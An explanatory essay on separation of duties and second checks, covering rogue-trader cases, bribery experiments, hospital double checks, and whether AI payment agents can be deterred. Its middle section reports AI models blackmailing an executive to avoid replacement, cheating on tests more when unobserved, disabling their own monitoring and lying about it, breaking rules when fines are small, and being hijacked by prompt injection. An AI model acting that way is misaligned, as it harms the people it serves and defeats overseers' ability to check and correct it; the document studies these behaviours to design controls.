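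In January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe and Japanese share prices fell. Leeson bought heavily, hoping for a recovery that did not come. He fled Singapore in late February, leaving losses that reached £827 million, more than the bank's capital. The Dutch group ING bought Barings for £1.

This was a failure of prevention. In the terms of the wire room, Leeson could authorise a transaction, record it and reconcile the record, so he needed no accomplice. Deterrence had little effect on him by the end, because every hidden loss made the consequences of confessing worse and gave him another reason to gamble on winning the money back. A separate settlement manager in 1992 could have exposed the account while the bank could still easily afford the loss.

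### Société Générale: a trader who knew the controls

The French bank Société Générale separated trading from settlement but still lost €4.9 billion in January 2008. Jérôme Kerviel had joined the bank in 2000 and spent his first years in the middle office, where staff process and check traders' deals. When he became a trader in 2005, he already knew what the checkers looked at and when.

Kerviel's job was to profit from small price differences between similar investments. He was supposed to pair each purchase with a matching sale, so that the bank would lose little if the whole market moved. Instead, he made large one-way bets on European share indexes and entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction, which made the two appear to cancel out on the bank's systems.

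Kerviel had to tend his fictitious trades constantly. He chose trades that the bank would not have to confirm or pay for immediately, then cancelled and replaced them before a check fell due. When control staff asked questions, he gave technical explanations and sometimes produced forged emails. The bank's internal investigation later found that its controls had produced more than 70 queries about his trading. Staff generally followed their procedures, but they tended to accept his answer and close the query.

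By the end of 2007 he had a gain of about €1.4 billion, which he also had to hide. In January 2008 he built up new bets of about €50 billion, more than the bank was worth. The bank uncovered the scheme when it contacted the other party to some of his supposed trades, who did not recognise them. Société Générale sold the positions over three days in a falling market.

Most of the earlier queries had been primed checks, because staff started with Kerviel's version and asked him to explain it. The check that succeeded started from someone else's records. Société Générale's separation of duties put more people between the trader and the books than Barings had, but it protected the bank only if those people were willing to look for evidence that Kerviel had not supplied.

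Kerviel has always said that his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it while it made money. French courts convicted him, but in 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed the bank from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of the bank's own failings. If his account is even partly right, some of the people who should have stopped him had a reason not to question his trades.

### Taking the employee away from the desk

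Kerviel took only four days off in 2007, and he later told investigators that this alone should have alerted his managers. A fraud that needs daily attention is hard to keep up while away from work. Banks therefore use compulsory leave, which requires staff in sensitive jobs to stay away from work for a continuous period while someone else does the job. The substitute may receive a query that the absent employee would have explained away, or notice that a trade has no real counterparty.

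In 1996, the Federal Reserve advised US banks to require employees to take at least two consecutive weeks away each year. It also advised them to block remote access during the absence, because an employee who can log in from home can keep a fraud going. Like a permanent gate, the rule applies to everyone in the role, but it detects fraud only after the employee has acted. It can uncover a concealed trading loss but can't stop a single fraudulent wire transfer.

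In the ACFE survey, organisations that used job rotation or compulsory leave had a median loss of $65,000, against $128,000 for those that didn't, and their frauds typically lasted eight months instead of 12. Only 27% of the organisations had such a policy. As with the other controls, the comparison doesn't prove that the policy reduced the losses. ACFE also lists refusal to take holidays as a warning sign, with a median loss of $250,000 in the cases where investigators saw it. Many honest people skip their holidays too, which is a good reason to require leave of everyone rather than treat skipped leave as evidence against one person.

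### The NSA after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had relied heavily on trusting its system administrators, who maintain computers and often need very wide access. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as an administrator, had copied from the agency's systems. That summer the NSA announced that administrators would need a second person present for certain sensitive work, such as copying data to a portable drive or entering a server room. Officials compared this two-person rule to the one for nuclear weapons.

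Snowden's case shows why an organisation might want prevention even where deterrence is strong. He faced decades in prison and must have expected the agency to identify him, since he publicly named himself within days of the first story. A harsher punishment would probably not have stopped him. A system that required a second administrator's approval to copy the files might have, unless he had found one who agreed with him.

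The rule was expensive because the NSA had about 1,000 system administrators. The agency also planned to automate much of their work. A 2016 report by the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not fully put its announced controls in place. It had not consistently secured its server racks or extended stronger log-in checks to all high-risk users.

### When two people decide together

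All these controls are based on the assumption that a second person makes wrongdoing harder. Some laboratory experiments on bribery have found the opposite.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), 192 participants in Munich played a game for real money over ten rounds. One player, the briber, could send up to 12 units to an official, and the experimenter tripled whatever was sent. The official could reject the bribe, or keep it and then choose whether to do the briber a favour. The favour gave the briber 16 units and cost the official 4 and the public 24. The public's loss fell either on other participants in the room or on a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The instructions used neutral language and did not mention bribery.

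Some bribers faced one official and others faced two, who had to agree. The two officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. After that, either could block the corrupt deal by continuing to refuse it.

Officials acting alone completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. If two officials decided independently, the chance that both would go along with a bribe would be the product of their individual chances, which can't be higher than either one. If everyone had the same 25% chance, pairs would have completed about 6% of the deals.

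The veto had surprisingly little effect. When the two officials disagreed at first, the deal still went through in 73% of cases if each received a full bribe and 53% if they split one. Schikora sorted the messages into 132 statements, only about 12% of which mentioned the harm to others. In more than three-quarters of the situations where someone raised it, someone also replied in favour of cooperating with the briber for profit.

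The pairs seem to have been better than individuals at working out how to make money from bribes, perhaps because they could discuss their decisions. The favour costs an official 4 units, so a selfish official in the last round should keep the bribe and do nothing in return. In earlier rounds, doing the favour could bring more bribes later, because the same players stayed together for all ten rounds. Pairs were more likely than lone officials to reward large bribes, and they tended to turn down small ones.

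This is strong evidence that a veto alone may not prevent collusion, but weaker evidence about the wire room. The officials in the game faced a fixed cost of 4 units instead of any risk of being caught and punished. Both profited from every bribe they accepted, and neither could earn anything by reporting the other. A bank approver normally receives the same salary whether or not a payment goes out, and a thief who offers the approver a share has to worry about being reported.

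### Whether the two can talk

Other experiments found that the four-eyes rule did reduce bribery. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student seminar paper at the University of Passau, suggested that the rule's effect might depend on whether the two people could talk. The paper contrasts Schikora's design with one by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, in which two people on the briber's side both had to agree to pay and could not communicate. The rule made no difference when they played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. That game also included a 0.3% chance that a bribe would be detected and the players thrown out with nothing.

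Horten then tested the idea with 177 people in groups of three, with one person playing a firm and two playing officials. The firm could offer a bribe, which succeeded only if both officials accepted. The officials could chat for 30 seconds before deciding in one version but not in the other.

Without the chat, individual officials accepted 50% of the bribes and both accepted 25%, the rate expected if they decided independently. With the chat, individuals accepted 52% and both accepted 41%. Officials made the same choice 79% of the time when they could talk and 50% when they could not. Talking helped them agree, which made a veto less likely, but it does not seem to have made them more willing to take bribes.

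The participants received snacks and drinks instead of the sums shown on their screens, and Horten had no version with a single official for comparison. The result is therefore only suggestive, but the mechanism is plausible. It would also matter for AI agents that can exchange messages before checking each other's work.

The four-eyes rule may work because it is uncertain how the second person will act. In another bribery experiment, Fan, Ying and colleagues found that the rule significantly reduced corruption by making the outcome less certain (*How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, 2019). The benefit disappeared completely when they added go-betweens who knew the smallest bribe an official would accept. Two people who have worked together in a wire room for ten years may know each other well enough to collude without a go-between.

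### When the checker becomes an accomplice

Bribery games are a small part of the research on dishonesty in groups. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 experimental treatments in which people could lie to increase their group's earnings, with 10,923 participants and 87,771 decisions in total.

One common task resembles the four-eyes rule. The first player rolls a die in private and reports the number. The second player sees the report, rolls another die and reports a number too. If the numbers match, both players receive money, and higher pairs pay more. Honest players would match only one time in six, so a pair that keeps reporting double sixes is almost certainly lying. The players can do this without discussing it, because the first can report a six that never came up and the second can then report a six as well.

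Groups lied more when they could gain more money and less when their lies hurt a third party. In repeated tasks, people lied more when their partners did and as the rounds went on. The earlier studies that Leib and colleagues cite found that people lie more when working together than alone. One explanation is that a lie feels more acceptable when it also helps a colleague.

The meta-analysis included only tasks in which nobody detected or punished the lies. Like Schikora's experiment, it shows how pairs behave without deterrence, so we can't use it to estimate how much deterrence an actual approval gate provides. Lying was also less common in field studies than in the laboratory, so the raw rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary workplaces.

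The experiments suggest that a second person is most likely to become an accomplice if they share the gain, work repeatedly with the same colleague and see no victim. Two traders whose bonuses come out of the same pool are in roughly this position, so if one approves the other's trades, the approval may give little protection. The wire room is safer if its approvers have no stake in the payments and the software assigns them at random after the payment has been prepared, so that the maker can't know whom to recruit. Random assignment works less well in small departments, because with three employees the maker can guess the approver half the time.

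An organisation can also make it riskier for a thief to rely on an accomplice. Writing for general readers, Leib suggests forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in the wrongdoing if they come forward. A thief who shares $4 million with an approver would then have to trust that person for years, knowing that the approver could escape punishment by confessing first. However, some people may join a fraud more readily if they know there is a way out. The promise is more useful against a scheme that continues for months than against a single wire transfer, where the money may be gone before anyone has second thoughts.

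## Can an AI agent be deterred?

Deterrence requires a penalty, a chance of detection, and someone who cares about both. A calculating employee who prepares wire transfers stays honest as long as the chance of detection (p) times the loss from being caught (L) is larger than the gain from theft. An AI agent that prepares the same payments has no salary, career or liberty to lose, so it is hard to say what L would be.

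### What an agent could lose

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests some substitutes for fines and prison. A developer can lower a learning agent's score when it colludes. An operator can reject an agent's output, restrict its access or keep it away from high-value transactions.

A bank can do most of this to a payment agent, and it is a sensible way to stop further damage. It works less well as a threat, because an agent often starts each job with only the text it receives. If a run misdirects a payment on Monday and the customer complains on Friday, that run is already over, and the bank can only restrict later ones. An employee who is considering theft, by contrast, knows that they could lose their own job for it. The bank could add a disciplinary record to the agent's instructions, but it would then have to test whether the record changed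 the agent's behaviour.

Some models act as though they have something to lose. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models as email assistants at a fictional company, where they could send messages without approval. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 86% of runs, even though it had no assigned goal to protect and the emails said its replacement would have the same priorities. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o almost never did. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

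This experiment is poor evidence that threats deter AI agents. A deterrent threat is conditional, so an employee who stays honest keeps the job. The model in the experiment was going to be replaced however well it behaved, so the threat gave it a reason to misbehave and no reason not to. A bank that promised to withdraw its agent after the first serious mistake might create the same situation once the agent had made one. Nick Leeson was in a similar position at Barings when his losses had become too large to confess. But Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model no honest way out, and it knew of no such case in real use when it published the results.

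The chance of detection, p, is easier to raise. A bank can log every tool an agent uses, which is far more than it can see of an employee's day. Good logs let the bank correct mistakes and recover some of the money. But if the agent loses nothing when it is caught, L is zero, and so is p × L, however good the logs are.

### Models that weigh a fine

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether a penalty changes what models do. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

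When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and didn't mention enforcement, 10 of the 12 models complied every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for its smaller Gemma 4. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, so small differences mean little, but these drops are large.

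Compliance dropped because breaking the rule saves $2,400, while the expected fine is only $240 if "unlikely" means one chance in ten. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop to a study of day-care centres, where more parents arrived late after the centres introduced a fine, because they treated it as a price. When the fine rose to $7,200 and an audit became likely, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%.

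The company would have paid the fine, so Gemini seems to have weighed its employer's money, as a purchasing clerk might. The experiment is therefore better evidence that penalties on a company can affect how its agents act than that anyone can penalise an agent.

### Does training count as a penalty?

The best case for deterring AI agents treats a low score in training as a penalty. A developer has the model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. If theft always scored badly, the model might avoid it as reliably as an employee who fears prison.

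But this kind of training changes the model's habits directly, which is closer to upbringing than to a threat. An agent working in the wire room usually receives no score, and the training can have worked even if the agent doesn't expect one. If the training succeeded, it would be better than deterrence, because the habit would also hold when nobody was looking.

But developers can penalise only what they detect, so training on the same scores could make a model honest in general or only where detection is likely. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that current training encourages models to behave well when they notice a test. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies theories of human crime to AI incidents, finds no sign in its cases that an agent anticipated punishment. It finds a closer parallel in what criminologists call restrictive deterrence,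 where punishment changes how people offend without stopping them.

A model that is honest by habit and one that is honest only when it thinks it would be caught lying could get the same test results. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare how a model behaves when it thinks someone is watching and when it doesn't.

### Conduct under observation

Anthropic made one such comparison with Opus 4. It ran the blackmail scenario 500 times with an added notice telling the model to decide first whether it was in a test or in real use. The model said the situation was real in 21.4% of the runs, and it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those. It said it was in a test in 64.8% of the runs, and it blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of those. In the rest, it didn't commit to either answer.

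The model received the same scenario every time, so differences in the situation can't explain the gap. The model's beliefs might not explain it either. The model could have been more likely to call the situation real in runs where it was already heading towards blackmail, and Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not match what drives its behaviour.

A newer test avoids this problem because the researcher supplied the cue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task it could complete by cheating. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task environment, but it suggests that sensitivity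 to tests can appear from one version to the next.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tried several notices on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model. Ghosh gave it 60 programming tasks, each with a test that demanded a wrong answer. The model could pass only by cheating, with code that treated that test as a special case.

| Sentence added to the model's instructions | Tasks with cheating, out of 60 |
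| --- | --- |
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| Notice of recording, with no reviewer named | 6 |
| An instruction not to special-case tests, with no observer mentioned | 1 |

The notices had no measurable effect on honest work. On 30 solvable versions of the tasks, the model passed 28 or 29 with each notice and 29 without one.

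Observation doesn't always help, though. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested whether models' reasoning mentioned hints that came with the questions. Models mentioned the hints in 20.7% of ordinary trials and 21.8% of trials where they knew someone was observing their reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance.

Suspecting a test can even give a model an excuse to act harmfully. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the UK AI Security Institute's test in which Mythos 5 had acted against real people. The model frequently decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

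### Good conduct is not always deterrence

Ghosh's notices don't fit the idea of deterrence well, although they look like deterrents at first. The most effective sentence mentioned no observer. And when Ghosh asked for a final report, the models admitted the special case in all 55 of the cheating runs examined in the first study, which an employee who feared dismissal would be unlikely to do.

Ghosh also offered Sonnet a second tool and falsely described it as neither recorded nor reviewed. If the model had been avoiding detection, it should have moved some of its cheating to that tool. It cheated on four of the 60 tasks, never with the second tool. It cheated on six when it had only the recording notice and on 24 with no notice. The experiment was too small to rule out a partial shift. But the notices seem at least as likely to have worked by reminding the model of a standard as by raising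 the prospect of detection, and Ghosh says the data can't separate the two.

The difference matters for work that nobody checks. A model that has been reminded of a standard may keep to it throughout the job, but one that behaves well only when it recognises a test will get excellent test results and then act differently when it handles real payments. If a payment agent misbehaved at the two rates at which Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, a bank would see about 65 bad runs in every 1,000 that the agent took for tests and about 550 in every 1,000 that it took for real. Those rates come from an extreme scenario, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would handle ordinary invoices, but they show how misleading a test could be.

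Employees, like AI agents, have an incentive to behave better in front of the boss. Random checks leave them unsure when they are being watched, and they remember what happened to the last person who was caught. An agent that could reliably recognise a check would not have that uncertainty.

Recent models very often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. It also reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when they knew they were being monitored, which made them harder to monitor.

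If the model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of trials, testers have little evidence about how it behaves when that thought doesn't come up. Only about 40 of 1,000 trials would provide such evidence. Even with no failures in those 40, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to 7.5% in such conditions, compared with 0.3% if the tester could count all 1,000. However, the model may consider the possibility of a test without believing it, and a model that also suspects a test during real work might behave well there for the same reason.

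In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks its models to behave consistently whether or not they think someone is testing or observing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company hasn't shown how far Mythos 5.2 does this. Anthropic reviewed the model's internal workings and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The published results give little indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

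A bank can still apply some of this evidence with little effort. It can tell its agent in the standing instructions that it records every session, and state the rules plainly. The agent should have these instructions before the work starts, because in 16 of the 55 cheating runs the model put the special case in the first version of the code, before it had run any tests. But the bank shouldn't remove an approval gate because of a notice whose effect may disappear with the next model.

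### Prevention without a motive

An approval gate works whatever the agent's motive, just as requiring a second log-in stops a lone thief whatever the thief's motive. The bank therefore doesn't need to know whether the agent is honest, confused or trying to look good in a test.

Instructions are a weaker safeguard than approval gates. When Anthropic told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate in the harshest version of its scenario fell from 96% to 37%. An instruction not to disclose confidential information reduced leaks from 96% to 75%. If the email software had held each message for approval, a person could have stopped the blackmail and the leaks in every run, but only if that person read the messages.

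Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found that telling models to seek approval was unreliable. A check outside the model, combined with a sandbox, cut harmful actions from 98.3% to 7.7% but also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. At that rate, staff in a wire room with 200 legitimate payments a day would have to sort out about 22 by hand.

The agent must also be unable to change the gate. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A bank should therefore keep approval settings, logs and approvers' credentials out of the agent's reach, just as it bars staff who set up access rights from sending money.

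### When a thief controls the agent

Prompt injection makes the agent's motives almost irrelevant. If hidden text in an invoice takes over the agent, even one with no dishonest tendencies could send money to the thief who wrote the text, and penalising the agent does nothing to the thief.

Ordinary lies can also fool models. In another of Anthropic's scenarios, someone claiming to work for a rival company emailed the model and asked for confidential blueprints. All 16 models sent them in at least some runs, without proof that the email was genuine. The models' goals conflicted with their own company's in this scenario, so the result doesn't show that they would do the same for any stranger.

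A gate can limit the loss even when the thief has full control of the agent. Suppose the bank lets its agent pay up to $1,000 at a time and $20,000 a day without approval. The daily limit is important because an agent can make thousands of small payments in a morning. If the bank takes three days to notice the fraud, it loses at most $60,000 in unapproved payments. To steal $4 million quickly, the thief also has to get a payment past an approver.

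These limits would also contain the damage from a faulty update or a dishonest habit that testing had missed. The bank can set them by deciding how much it could afford to lose, without estimating how likely the agent is to misbehave.

### Deterring the people behind the agent

The people who give a payment agent its tasks, set its permissions or benefit if it cuts corners can lose their salaries or go to prison, even though the agent can't. An approval gate can deter them as it deters a dishonest clerk, provided that the bank puts it in the right place.

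| Person | What they could do through the agent | What would make it harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee who gives the agent its tasks | Add a false invoice to a genuine batch | Someone else approves the payments |
| Administrator who sets its tools and limits | Raise its spending limit for an afternoon | A second administrator approves each change |
| Manager with a cost target | Tell it to put savings before a rule | Software enforces the rule and logs the manager's messages |

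The first row is easy to get wrong, because the four-eyes rule keeps its deterrent effect only if the approver can't instruct the agent. A bank might have an agent prepare payments and the employee in charge of it approve them, and count the two as a maker and a checker. If that employee also writes the agent's instructions, one person can do both jobs.

Managers can also get a rule broken without breaking it themselves. When the purchasing assistant's instructions included a manager's blanket permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine that Okamoto and colleagues tried. Urgency was even more damaging, as a user who pleaded a deadline brought every model down to 9% compliance or less when the regulation was worded as a neutral fact and the fine was small. An instruction to follow the law whatever the user asked brought only one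 of the 12 models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, back to 100%.

A manager who orders an AI agent to break the law may feel safer than one who orders a clerk to, because the agent won't resent the order or mention it to a friend. But the agent leaves a written trail. In 96% of the violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation, so a manager who had read the answer would find it hard to claim ignorance of it. The trail deters managers only if they know that someone keeps the messages and may read them.

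The company itself can also gain when its agent breaks a rule, and regulators can fine the company. Some agents responded directly to news of enforcement. When the instructions said that another company had been fined, compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 8% to 92%. But a small fine made several models less obedient, so a company that is serious about a rule shouldn't leave its agent to weigh the fine against the savings. It can have the purchasing software block uncertified suppliers and let a named employee approve exceptions, which gives that employee a personal reason to ask whether the deadline is real.

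## How many errors does a second person catch?

An approval gate stops a payment to the wrong account only if the approver notices that the account is wrong. How often that happens depends on the approver's skill and attention, on whether the two people tend to make the same mistakes, and on whether the first person takes less care because someone else will check.

### The arithmetic of double checking

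Suppose a bank employee gets one payment in 100 wrong, and a colleague who checks each payment independently misses 20% of the errors. In 1,000 payments, the employee makes 10 errors and the colleague misses two of them.

This assumes that the colleague is equally likely to catch every error. But if a supplier has given both of them an out-of-date account number, neither has any reason to query it. Mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. If half of the employee's 10 errors are ones that both people would miss, those five get through. The colleague also misses one of the other five, so the bank sends six wrong payments instead of two.

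The employee may also become less careful, knowing that a colleague will check. If that doubles the number of errors, 12 wrong payments get through, which is more than with no check.

| 1,000 payments | Errors the employee makes | Errors the colleague catches | Errors that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Independent check | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Half of errors fool both people | 10 | 4 | 6 |
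| Half fool both, and the employee errs twice as often | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The colleague catches eight errors in both the best case and the worst, so a manager who judged the check by the number of errors caught could not tell the two cases apart.

More generally, let s be the share of errors that fool both people, m the fraction of the other errors that the checker misses, and k the number of errors the first person makes for each one they would have made alone. The check multiplies the number of errors that get through by k × (s + (1 − s) × m), so it helps only if this is less than 1. In the example, s is 0.5 and m is 0.2, so the bracket is 0.6 and the check does harm once the employee makes more than about 1.67 times as many errors as they would alone. If no errors fooled both people, the check would do harm only once the employee made more than five times as many.

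The usual argument for a second checker assumes that the two people miss errors independently. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of an inspector who finds 70% of faulty parts. An equally good second inspector would find 70% of the remaining 30%, so the pair would find 91%.

Real pairs are likely to find less than this, even if they never speak to each other, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose every inspector finds the obvious half of the faults, but each finds only 40% of the other half. One inspector still finds 70% overall. A second inspector finds no more of the obvious faults but raises the share of hard ones found from 40% to 64%, so the pair finds 82% overall.

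A second person's chance of catching an error also depends on its cause. ISMP, the US institute that promotes selective double checks, distinguishes random slips from errors caused by the surroundings. A second nurse is unlikely to repeat a colleague's miscalculation of a dose, but both may misread the label when two drugs come in nearly identical packaging.

### Second checks on hospital wards

Much of the research comes from hospitals. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), an opinion article against compulsory double checks, draws on two large studies by Westbrook's own team. In the first, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 patients at a Sydney children's hospital in 2016. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts. Apart from bad timing, the reviewer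 counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, so the totals include minor lapses.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 where nurses skipped the check or left it incomplete. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The interval is wide partly because only 231 doses lacked a full double check.

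The policy required independent checks and explained, with a flow chart, how to do them. Observers saw independent checks on 36 doses, or 1%. For another 92.5% of doses, the check was primed, meaning one nurse told the other at least one detail to be checked. The study is therefore good evidence that primed checks do little, but it can't show whether independent checks work.

ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential to a second person's check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

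The policy let the Sydney nurses choose whether to double-check another 1,577 doses, including lower-risk medicines such as creams and vitamins. They double-checked 416 of these, and the odds of an error were 29% lower with a double check (odds ratio 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). One explanation is that a nurse who asks for help often has a particular doubt, so the colleague knows what to look for. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. But nurses who ask may also be more careful in other ways, and the researchers could not fully adjust for that.

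Each double check in the study took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, so a modest benefit has to be weighed against a lot of nursing time.

Earlier studies don't settle the question. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 of them in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and rated three as good quality. One linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. In a reply to the review, PSQH pointed out that six of the studies had measured only compliance. The review therefore points more to a shortage of evidence than to a failure of double checks.

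An older study, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, did find fewer errors with double checks than with single checks (2.12 versus 2.98 per 1,000 medicines). This 29% reduction amounts to less than one error per 1,000 medicines, and the researchers questioned whether it mattered clinically.

*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies from other dangerous industries, such as aviation and chemical processing. The review found that two checkers detected no more errors than one, according to *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026), the plan for a study in British hospitals.

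### Trials with planted errors

Researchers can measure detection more directly by planting errors in a simulation, because they then know how many there are to find. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checking with a simulated sepsis patient. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs noticed a wrong dose (33%), against two of the 22 in the single-check group (9%). Every double-checking pair noticed a wrong vial, against 54% with a single check.

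Westbrook's team published a larger trial in March 2026, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 two-hour simulations, two nurses used single checks for some sets of medicines and independent double checks for others, in random order. The nurses had 640 opportunities to detect an error across 1,160 doses.

Independent double checks caught 77.7% of the errors, and single checks caught 66.3%. After adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher with double checks (95% confidence interval 1% to 21%), but only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited. The last column below shows what two people would have caught if each had matched the single-check rate and their misses had been independent.

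| Errors caught | Single check | Double check | Two independent checkers, in theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 trial, all nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| 2026 trial, experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| 2026 trial, early-career nurses | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 17% |
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 79% |

Experienced nurses came close to the theoretical figure, while early-career nurses fell far short of it. The pairs in the 2018 trial did better than the theory allows. Perhaps two people who talk can resolve a doubt that each would have ignored alone. But with only about 20 pairs in each group, chance could explain much of the difference.

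The 2026 result is the best evidence here for keeping error checks on experts. Experienced nurses working alone found fewer errors than newer nurses did, and they benefited much more from a second check. A hospital that exempted nurses from the check after five years would have exempted the group that benefited more.

However, the researchers chose nurses by length of service rather than track record, so the trial can't show how much a second check adds for someone who almost never errs. They also planted errors in a large share of the doses, which probably made the nurses more alert than an approver whose colleague gets one payment in 10,000 wrong.

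The early-career nurses seem to have relaxed when they knew a second check would follow. Their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. If they caught 73% of errors alone, they caught about 58% as first checker, and so missed roughly 1.6 times as many. That is close to the ratio of 1.67 at which the bank's check in the earlier example starts to do harm. The trial found no significant difference between single and double checks for this group, so it doesn't prove that double checks made them worse overall.

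Westbrook's article describes the trial's results less favourably, stating that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. This figure can't describe the pairs' combined performance, because double checks caught more errors overall. It may refer to how each nurse performed within a pair.

The independent checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and the nurses overwhelmingly said they were not feasible on a busy ward. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten the checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers. So even if independent checks work, nurses at a hospital that requires them may do primed checks instead.

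### How effort falls when work is shared

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task alone. It can affect both people, since the first may rely on the second to catch mistakes and the second may assume the first has already caught them.

Cymek tested this with a task based on reading breast X-rays, in which volunteers searched images for rare targets. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting the images after the other. In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked. Neither inspector relaxed, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms.

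In the second experiment, the second inspector saw the first one's marks, as in a primed check. Second inspectors spent significantly less time searching than first inspectors, but they also raised fewer false alarms, and pairs still found more targets than individuals did.

Some of the earlier studies that Cymek reviews were less favourable to adding a second person. In one simulation of a chemical plant, people who monitored an automated system in pairs each checked so few of its decisions that together they checked about as many as one person working alone.

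In another study, people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time on it and missed more errors only when the first reader was highly reliable. This is a serious problem for gates on proven experts, because colleagues may read an expert's work less carefully the better that expert's record is. The same could happen to a person who approves payments for an AI agent with a spotless log.

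People may be less swayed by a colleague's good reputation when they can see the colleague's mistakes. In an experiment on inspecting copper parts, researchers told some second inspectors that the first inspector was highly experienced. These inspectors found as many flaws as those who weren't told this, perhaps because all of them could see that the first inspector had missed about a third of the flaws.

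People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even when they work alone. Cymek calls this the low-prevalence effect, which researchers have found in searches such as baggage screening. If the senior employee in the wire room gets one payment in 10,000 wrong, about one error a year reaches the approver. The 20% miss rate in the earlier arithmetic may therefore be too low for an approver who checks only this employee.

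### A hospital that ended compulsory double checks

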